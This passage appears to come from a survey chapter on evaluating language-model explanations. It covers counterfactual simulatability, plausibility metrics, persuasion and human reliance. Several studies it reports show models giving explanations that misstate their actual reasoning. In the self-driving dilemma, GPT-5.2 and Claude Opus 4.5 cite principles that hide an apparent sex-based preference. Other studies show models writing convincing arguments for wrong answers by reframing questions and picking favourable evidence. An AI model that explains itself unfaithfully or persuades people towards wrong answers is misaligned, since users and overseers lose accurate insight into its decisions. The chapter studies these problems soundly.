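A predictor who is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

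$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalised gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalised gain is 9/30 = 0.30. A rise from 90 to 99 per cent is also nine points, but its normalised gain is 9/10 = 0.90. A value of 1 means every prediction became correct, 0 means accuracy did not change, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse.

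Both measures are net figures. A gain of nine correct answers in 100 predictions could mean nine corrected mistakes, or 15 corrected mistakes and six new ones. The normalised gain becomes unstable when predictors are nearly perfect without help, because a handful of answers can change it a lot.

In January 2026, Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 language models, including the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. For six of them, a program turned each row of a table into a short description, and the model gave one of two answers with an explanation. The counterfactual input was another real row that differed in at most two features. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000. Five language models, some of them among the 18 tested, served as predictors.

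| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest gain) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest gain) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 |

On average, every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour. Size mattered among the smallest models, but a model with only four billion parameters scored highest, and larger proprietary models did not consistently beat smaller ones. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

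The size of the gain depended heavily on the predictor, so an explanation has no single simulatability score that holds for every reader. The two strongest predictors gained about five points, and the other three gained 11 to 12. The strongest two had fewer mistakes to correct, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because their normalised gains were also smaller, at about 0.23 compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the others.

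When the model's answer had stayed the same, the three weaker predictors wrongly expected it to change in 30 to 39 per cent of cases. Explanations cut this to between 15 and 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues think the explanations corrected a bias in the predictors. But any firm argument for the original answer might have helped by making a change seem less likely. Comparing a model's own explanations with another model's is one way to test this.

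### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations can improve predictions on average even if some of them are misleading. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and then predict the wrong answer. Among the ten models for which they give figures, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B. It was 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. These figures include cases that the predictors might have got wrong without the explanation, so they don't show how often an explanation turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

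In one case, a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the car should not deliberately turn towards pedestrians, and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were on the crossing. GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

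In both versions, GPT-5.2 chose the outcome in which the men died. That fits a preference for sparing women, which the explanation doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same pair of choices after appealing to a principle against taking active measures to harm people. But each model answered each version only once, and a choice between two equally bad outcomes might vary from run to run. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily because it had to pick one. That explanation could be perfectly faithful, but it gets no credit on this test because it doesn't help anyone predict the model's choices.

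Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times to check how much random variation in the models' answers mattered. A predictor who always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 0.36 and 0.35, so random variation accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Results also differed greatly by subject. The average normalised gain was 0.43 for diabetes and only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models wrote explanations that made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −0.30 for Gemma 3 12B. Reporting only the average across subjects would hide this.

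### Highlights and sentences in the same test

Mayne and colleagues tested only self-explanations. In their June 2026 study, Hong and Roth used the same test for verbalised attributions and self-explanations. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage, and three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They gave GPT-5 mini the first question, the tested model's answer and an explanation of that answer, and had it predict the tested model's answer to the second question. The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and records the effect on the answer.

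The main score was exact match, the share of predictions identical to the model's answer apart from trivial differences in form. The table gives the range of gains across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in exact match (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Top-ranked sentence, quoted in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Top-ranked sentence and its top-ranked word, in a template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
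| Post-hoc rationale | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Top-ranked word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that it matters whether an explanation quotes a single word or a whole sentence as evidence, and that fluency alone helps little. A word such as "Arthur", quoted without its sentence, hardly helps anyone predict the model's answer to a different question. Rewriting the evidence in smoother prose removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence.

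The details suggest that some of these gains came from explanations revealing parts of the passage, which the judge's prompt did not include. For example, one quoted sentence stated that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method for reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version kept the patent but dropped the invention. A judge predicting an answer about the invention would then have lacked the relevant fact, whatever the explanation showed about the model.

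For Llama 3, one of the three models, the top-ranked sentence from the passage raised exact match by 16.9 points and a random sentence raised it by 4.5, so the ranking did identify useful sentences. But the gain from sentences was fragile. Adding the top-ranked word to the same sentence roughly halved it, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the sentence alone fell to 3.9 points. The gain from reasoning traces held up much better, at 17.9 points.

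In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small "student" model to imitate each larger model's answers, either from the answers alone or from answers and explanations. This predictor had the passage when it answered new questions. Adding quoted sentences to the training data changed exact match by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Adding reasoning traces raised it by 15.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Mistral, the second of the three models. Learning from explanations is a different task from reading them, but this result is consistent with the suspicion that the quoted sentences had mainly supplied missing text.

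The large advantage of reasoning traces over post-hoc rationales doesn't hold in every study. Hong and Roth's traces averaged only 31 to 36 words, and some of the post-hoc rationales were empty or incomplete. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user were more useful than their reasoning traces. Those traces averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so a predictor had to find the relevant reasons in much more text.

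### How much of the gain concerns the model?

An explanation can improve predictions by revealing how a particular model decides, or by teaching the predictor about the task. For example, a trace that works through a passage on steam engines helps predict the answers of any model that reads the passage competently. Hong and Roth tested for this second effect by giving the judge one model's trace and asking it to predict another model's answers.

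Llama 3's traces added 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama 3, and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models. This suggests that about three-quarters of the benefit transfers. But the comparison also changes which model is being predicted, and some models are harder to predict than others. A fairer comparison would keep the predicted model fixed and change only the trace.

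| Model predicted | Gain with its own trace | Average gain with the other models' traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 20.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 21.0 | 1.3 |

On this comparison, other models' traces provided between 87 and 94 per cent of the gain. Qwen 2.5's traces were more useful for predicting Llama 3 than for predicting Qwen 2.5. On the first comparison, this would have counted as negative self-knowledge.

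Mayne and colleagues ran a stricter version. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a different family of models, but only if the other model had given the same answer to the original question. They also excluded predictors related to the models involved. Averaged by family, normalised gains were 0.30 to 0.36 with a model's own explanations and 0.28 to 0.33 with the substitutes. The advantage of 0.02 to 0.04 was statistically significant for all five families.

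One of their cases shows where the advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the strongest reason. Claude put more weight on her low salary and junior post, given her age and degree. In the counterfactual input, she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they had the other model's.

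Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Reasoning models might get the advantage from a reasoning trace that wasn't given to any other model, although the Gemma 3 models don't write one and still had a small advantage. But as with Binder and colleagues' results, the advantage needn't come from introspection. A model that generally treats short tenure as a warning sign is likely to mention it in explanations and use it in predictions.

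A model's own explanations can be informative about it even if substitutes predict its behaviour almost as well. If two lenders both refuse people with large debts, a reader can correctly predict one lender's decisions from the other's explanation. The small advantage of the model's own explanation over a substitute measures only how much it adds to what a competent outsider would have written.

Mills and colleagues designed the ALMANACS benchmark to limit how much knowing the subject helps predict a model's answers. They wrote questions without objectively correct answers, on topics such as hiring, moral dilemmas and power-seeking by AI systems, so an explanation that merely teaches the subject should be less useful. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and some phrases appear only in the test questions. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations,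 then estimated the probability that the model would answer "yes" to a new question.

Mills and colleagues found that none of the explanation methods consistently improved these estimates. They scored the estimates by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual ones (0 is perfect). GPT-4 scored 0.10 on one small model and 0.08 on another without explanations, 0.10 on both with the models' own written explanations, and 0.10 and 0.08 with verbalised attention scores, a kind of feature attribution.

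GPT-4 did make better predictions when Mills and colleagues gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use good explanations. But the two models dated from 2023 and had three and seven billion parameters, and Mayne and colleagues later found that very small models wrote the least useful explanations. The control condition was also hard to improve on, because ten answered questions already reveal a good deal about a model.

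### When people make the predictions

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as LLM judges. Twenty-eight student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Participants had to predict its answer if someone modified the Oscars to the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

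With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a normalised gain of only 0.05. There were 100 judgements for each of seven kinds of follow-up question, so the rise amounts to 14 extra correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Participants' confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations came in the second phase of the study, so some of the rise in confidence may reflect practice.

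The LLM judges seemed to benefit much more than people did. Their accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 15 with the stronger GPT-4.1. However, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one condition, most of GPT-3.5's apparent gain came from attempting more questions. It attempted 57 per cent of the questions without explanations and 91 per cent with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 48 to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84 to 88 per cent.

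Participants also wrote their reasons. They tended to do well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned a programme of free and cheaper school lunches for eligible pupils, and a participant used it to predict what GPT-4 would answer about guaranteed lunches. In other cases, the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. A participant who read that a dealer could buy an aeroplane "if all conditions align" couldn't tell what GPT-4 would answer once the conditions had changed. Convincing details sometimes led participants to change a correct guess to a wrong one.

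### Predicting open-ended answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore ask whether an explanation narrows down what the output will contain. They split it into small units of information, such as "mention the key event", and find new inputs to which those units apply. *Precision* is how often the model then does what the explanation implies:

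$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units of the explanation that appear in the new output}}{\text{all units of the explanation}}$$

For medical advice, this fraction includes only units that recommend an action. *Generality* is the variety of inputs the explanation applies to, calculated as one minus their average similarity. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original input has low generality, even if it perfectly predicts the model's outputs on them.

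Student annotators scored GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of its news summaries and medical suggestions. For summaries, precision was 0.81 with reasoning traces and 0.89 with post-hoc rationales, and generality was about 0.5. For medical suggestions, precision was 0.51 and 0.59 respectively, and generality was 0.20 and 0.26. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explanations work better for skills that a model applies in a similar way each time than for tasks that draw on stored knowledge. For example, if someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the best advice may change completely.

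The prompts contributed to this contrast. For summaries, they required the model to describe its approach in abstract terms without revealing the topic, which made the explanations general. The medical test was also less reliable, because GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57 per cent of the medical explanations into units, compared with 96 per cent for news. There was also no condition without explanations. Most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway, so a precision of 0.89 doesn't show how much the explanations improved their predictions.

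### The choice of counterfactual inputs

A researcher can make the same explanations look useful or useless by choosing different follow-up questions. Mayne and colleagues illustrate one danger with an example from a 2024 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which there was no reason to include in the explanation. A wrong prediction would therefore be due to the predictor's missing knowledge rather than a fault in the explanation.

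Staying close to the original input reduces this problem. When Mayne and colleagues allowed more features to differ, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily. But changing only one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together, and it may produce impossible cases. An automatic method once changed a breast cancer patient's age to between 30 and 39 but left the statement that she had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Using real rows from a dataset avoids such contradictions.

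Changing two features at once makes it harder to tell what an explanation left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was black and divorced earned less than that. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted something that mattered, but this pair of inputs can't show which of the two it was. Across the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed, but that average doesn't show what happened in this case.

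How much an explanation helps also depends on the difficulty of the follow-up questions. In Hong and Roth's January study, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its reasoning traces. When the follow-up questions added background facts, accuracy was 82 per cent without a trace and one point higher with one. When the questions replaced words such as "all" with "some", the trace raised accuracy by 23 points, from 33 to 56 per cent. The model, the kind of explanation and the judge were the same in both cases. Testing only the first kind of question would have made the explanations seem almost worthless.

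The right counterfactual inputs therefore depend on what the reader wants to predict. An applicant deciding how much debt to repay needs a test that changes the debt by realistic amounts. A regulator who suspects discrimination by postcode needs a test that changes the postcode and keeps the finances the same. An explanation that mentions only the debt could do well on the applicant's test and fail the regulator's.

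## Plausibility: why written explanations convince

An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg stress that it can do so whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model's prediction is correct. An explanation can also be plausible when its claims are false. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which concerns answers about pictures, uses "plausible" to describe how a text reads as a rationale, whether or not its claims match the picture.

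Suppose a lender's model refuses a reliable applicant because of their postcode, but gives the explanation "The repayments would take up more than half of the applicant's income." A loan officer who doesn't check the form may find this convincing, even though the true figure is a fifth, the model refused for a different reason, and the refusal was a mistake. "I refused because of the postcode" would be true and faithful, but few loan officers would accept it as a good reason.

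### From marked words to sentences

For highlights, researchers usually measured plausibility by comparing the words a model had picked with the words people had marked. *ERASER* does this with a ratio called intersection over union:

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{\text{words that both the model and the person marked}}{\text{words that either of them marked}}$$

Suppose a person marks "was disappointed by its length" in a film review, and the model marks "disappointed by its". The two selections share three of the five words marked in total, a ratio of 0.6, and *ERASER* counts anything above 0.5 as a match. The F1 score is 0.75, which combines the share of the model's words that the person also marked (3/3) with the share of the person's words that the model also marked (3/5).

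People agreed fairly well about which words to mark, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets with agreement figures. Human highlights are therefore a usable standard for what people consider relevant but, as *ERASER* acknowledges, not for what the model used. If a model rated a review negative because of the word "Iran", which annotators had not marked, a highlight on "Iran" would be faithful but score zero against the human highlights.

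The same approach works badly for sentences, because people can explain one answer in many ways. For the e-SNLI pair about the stick and the empty-handed adult, suppose the human explanation is "Someone holding a stick is not empty-handed." A model could make the same point by writing "You need a hand to carry a stick", which shares only "a stick" with the human text. If it instead wrote "Someone holding a stick is empty-handed", it would contradict the human explanation, yet all six of its words and four of its five adjacent word pairs would appear in the human text. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts matches of this kind.

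Camburu and colleagues collected three human explanations for every test pair. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that BLEU, using two of these as references, scored the third about the same as mediocre explanations from a system. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations for questions about images. The best correlation was only 0.293, and on one dataset with complex, speculative explanations, BLEU did not correlate significantly with the ratings.

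BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings rather than exact words, only partly solves the problem. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), both scores tracked human ratings of grammar but often differed from human ratings of whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. Researchers still use them as a sign of plausibility. Sun reports a best BLEU score of 10.6 out of 100 for one family of models on one dataset. A score that low could mean the explanations were poor, or that they were good but worded differently from the reference texts.

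Collecting more human explanations helps, but Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that in tasks such as detecting hate speech, people with different backgrounds and values reach different verdicts for different reasons. Researchers can avoid reference texts by asking people to rate the explanation. They can also ask people to rate the answer with and without the explanation to measure how much it changes their ratings.

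### Good arguments for wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions and chose the second-best answer to each. They told language models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely right. Three crowd workers rated how convincing each answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the model's explanation.

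The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's. All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. Before any explanation, the three groups' ratings already differed by up to 0.78, which is more than any explanation changed them, so the results are weak evidence of which model persuades best. The answers were only slightly worse than the right ones, which made them easier to defend.

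One of the examples shows how an explanation can support a wrong answer with mostly true statements. The first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water. The second, that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to argue that the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, and did so by treating the task as a test of whether the second was a complete summary. It correctly noted that the clothes and the path were missing, but these omissions don't affect whether the second sentence follows from the first.

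This is one of ten persuasive strategies that Ajwani and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo look for, and they call it reframing the question. It appeared in 92 to 95 per cent of the explanations for sentence pairs, depending on the model and the original label. On the commonsense questions, 79 to 90 per cent of explanations emphasised the answer's advantages over the alternatives, and 67 to 79 per cent selected favourable evidence. Exaggerated confidence was common in both tasks, while appeals to authority never exceeded 5 per cent. These figures partly reflect the instructions, which were to argue one side and, for the commonsense questions, to give a reason to reject each alternative. Ajwani and colleagues expect the same strategies in explanations of right answers, so finding one doesn't show that an answer is wrong. They didn't test which strategies affected the ratings.

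In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against the right answer and one wrong answer to each of 100 commonsense questions. For example, it argued for "bedroom" as a place to listen to the radio in private because a bedroom is a private space, and against it because many households share bedrooms. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in all. The table shows the change from ratings without any argument, with the figure for social situations first and general common sense second.

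| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more likely, as expected, but made right answers seem *less* likely. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. The drop could also reflect different raters, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Different raters can't explain why wrong answers about social situations averaged 2.81 with a supporting argument and 1.85 with an opposing one. Neither argument contained new evidence about the situation.

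On harder questions, people have less knowledge with which to judge an argument. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 participants 40 questions each from a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. Each question came with an AI's answer and explanation, and 10 of the 40 answers were right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and named its main source. In the roughly two-thirds of cases where they named the explanation, trust averaged 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. Where they named their own knowledge, it averaged 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

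This second gap may partly reflect how people answered, since someone who recognises a right answer will naturally credit their own knowledge. But the near-tie in the first comparison means the explanations barely helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants generally placed the most trust in explanations that read like sober expert writing, while flattery and emotional appeals worked less well.

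### Length and tone

Changes that add no useful evidence can make an explanation more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each person judged answers to 40 questions, chosen to include many that the models were unsure of. The researchers measured how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it is 0.5 for someone who is guessing.

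People given ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and stated certainty of the models' responses. The shortest responses, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for the longest responses and 0.57 for the shortest.

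Palta and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between an argument's length and its effect on ratings. The two results are compatible. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately made some responses about ten times as long as others, on subjects most participants knew little about. Palta and colleagues looked only at natural variation in the length of GPT-4o's arguments, on questions anyone could answer.

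Stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence, which was highest when the model said "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". This need not mislead people, because when the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

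Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined a subtler kind of confidence, conveyed by the wording of an argument. They had a model reason step by step about whether the behaviour in 400 social situations, each presented with a picture and a short text, was acceptable. They left some of the reasoning sound and added one flaw to the rest. They also made the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("clearly", "definitely"). Each of 800 participants saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

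| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A step or premise missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw for participants to notice and the most common one in the reasoning that six models wrote without interference. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

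With a hedged tone, 50.4 per cent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 per cent for a neutral tone and 40.5 per cent for a confident one. These figures seem low enough to include responses to sound reasoning, where any reported error was a false alarm. A confident tone may therefore have made people less ready to report an error whether or not there was one, although the effect was clearest where a step was missing.

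In Park and colleagues' study, tone barely affected agreement or trust, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have missed the effect it did have. "I am sure" had a strong effect in Steyvers and colleagues' study, which may be because participants there were judging facts they mostly didn't know, while Park and colleagues' participants could consult their own moral opinions. Participants who overlooked a flaw trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who had read sound reasoning, while those who spotted one gave it 1.99.

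### Who does the rating

Plausibility depends on what the reader knows, so the choice of raters can change an explanation's plausibility ratings. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may impress a lay reader while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong.

In the 2025 paper *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared how nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated replies in 20 excerpts from conversations about a credit decision or a diabetes risk assessment. In each excerpt, a user asked about the prediction and received two replies, one from a template and one from an OpenAI language model, which participants rated from 1 to 5.

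| Quality rated | Experts: template | Experts: language model | Laypeople: template | Laypeople: language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Factual correctness, SHAP replies only | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Both groups found the language model's replies more plausible and more useful than the template's. The experts nevertheless rated them as less factually correct. Laypeople rated them as slightly more correct, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.42), so it doesn't show that laypeople believed the language model was more accurate. On average, they didn't notice the loss of accuracy that the experts reported.

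The experts gave their lowest marks to replies about SHAP scores. The designers had flipped the direction of the chart to make it easier for users, but the language model sometimes read it in the usual direction and reported a feature's effect backwards. These errors are as fluent as correct statements, so readers will notice them only if they check the chart.

The factual ratings were unreliable. Agreement was close to zero in both groups (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.02 and 0.04, where 1 is perfect), even among the three raters in each group who agreed most. For usefulness, it was 0.56 and 0.42. People similar to the intended readers can therefore rate whether a text is clear and useful to them, but averaging their impressions of factual correctness is a poor substitute for checking each claim against the scores. The expertise a rater needs also depends on the claim. An AI researcher can tell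 whether a sentence reports a SHAP value correctly, but a doctor can better judge an argument about glucose.

LLM judges cannot easily replace human raters. After reading a supporting argument, the 17 language models that Palta and colleagues tested rated right answers higher on average, whereas people rated them lower. In Ajwani and colleagues' study, one LLM judge gave every wrong answer in one set the same score after reading the explanations.

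### When a plausible explanation is good evidence

Plausibility still has value, because an explanation has to make sense to people before they can use it. The experts in Feustel and colleagues' study rated the template 4.54 for factual correctness but only 2.94 for usefulness, so a text can be accurate and still be of little use to its reader.

Plausibility can also be evidence about the model. If an explanation of a medical prediction cites the factors that a doctor would consider, the model may well have learned something sound. If it cites asthma as a reason to expect a *good* recovery from pneumonia, the doctor has reason to be alarmed. For written explanations specifically, Camburu argues that networks can often guess the right label for an e-SNLI pair from accidental patterns in the wording, but that producing a correct explanation from those patterns is much harder. A network that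 writes correct explanations is therefore more likely to have learned the task.

How strong this evidence is depends on how often an unsound model would also have a plausible explanation. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{plausible})}{P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{plausible})} = \frac{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{plausible} \mid \text{unsound})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}$$

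Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and an attribution method gives plausible results for 90 per cent of sound models and 30 per cent of unsound ones. A plausible result then raises the probability that the model is sound from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose a fluent writer produces a plausible text 95 per cent of the time, whether the model is sound or unsound. A plausible text then leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

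The inference therefore works when the explanation is tied closely enough to the model's behaviour that a bad reason would show, and fails when the model can get a good reason from somewhere else. Camburu's networks learned to explain from one dataset, but a modern language model was trained on a great many explanations and can supply a standard argument for a decision it reached in another way. Training a model to imitate human explanations, or selecting the texts that raters like best, makes this problem worse.

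The inference also depends on the reader's knowledge being right. A loan officer prejudiced against young borrowers will find "the applicant is too young" plausible, and an expert may reject a real pattern that nobody had noticed.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a measure of faithfulness. But it compared a small number of models, and larger models tended to write better explanations overall. The correlation doesn't show that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is more likely to be faithful.

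Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that designers shouldn't pursue plausibility at all. They regard it as an incentive of the explainer, who may want to persuade, and call its pursuit an ethical issue. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. For that judge, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their objection doesn't rule out clear writing, which also makes bad reasons easier to recognise. An explanation of a bad decision should often be unconvincing, so a high average plausibility rating isn't necessarily a good sign. Rating explanations of right and wrong answers separately is more informative. In Fan and colleagues' study, the two ratings differed by 0.06 on a seven-point scale where people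 relied on the explanation.

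## Reliance: do people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

People in Fan and colleagues' study trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, which is a problem, but trust ratings don't show what people would do with those answers. *Trust* is an attitude towards a system, while *reliance* is the behaviour of accepting its output and acting on it. A loan officer who rates their trust in a model at five out of seven may still overrule it on the next application. Someone else may doubt the model but follow it because overruling it means an hour of paperwork.

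Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, is rejecting a right answer. An explanation supports appropriate reliance if it helps people avoid both, so a rise in acceptance alone is not an improvement.

### Measuring reliance

Let *r* be the share of a model's right answers that people accept, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Ideally *r* would be 1 and *w* would be 0. If a share *c* of the model's answers are right, then

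$$\text{correct judgements} = c\,r + (1-c)(1-w)$$

and an explanation that changes *r* and *w* changes the share of correct judgements by

$$c\,\Delta r - (1-c)\,\Delta w$$

Suppose an explanation is merely persuasive, raising acceptance of right and wrong answers by ten percentage points each. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of correct judgements rises by eight points. If it is right half the time, the share doesn't change, and if it is right 30 per cent of the time, the share falls by four points. Yet people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the first case than in the last. Accuracy can therefore rise through persuasion alone, and a study has to report *r* and *w* separately to rule this out.

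Trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, had 136 people judge a small language model's answers to questions about short passages. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, one passage said that Genghis Khan received the title Khagan after his death, but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Depending on their group, participants saw highlights or text, produced by people or by machines, or no explanation. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. Highlights from a gradient method got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest average performance. As Pafla and colleagues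 acknowledge, some distrust was bound to help when half of the answers were wrong, so the pattern might not hold for a more reliable model.

### The warning from feature-based explanations

Several early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people could spot fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation without reading the explanation.

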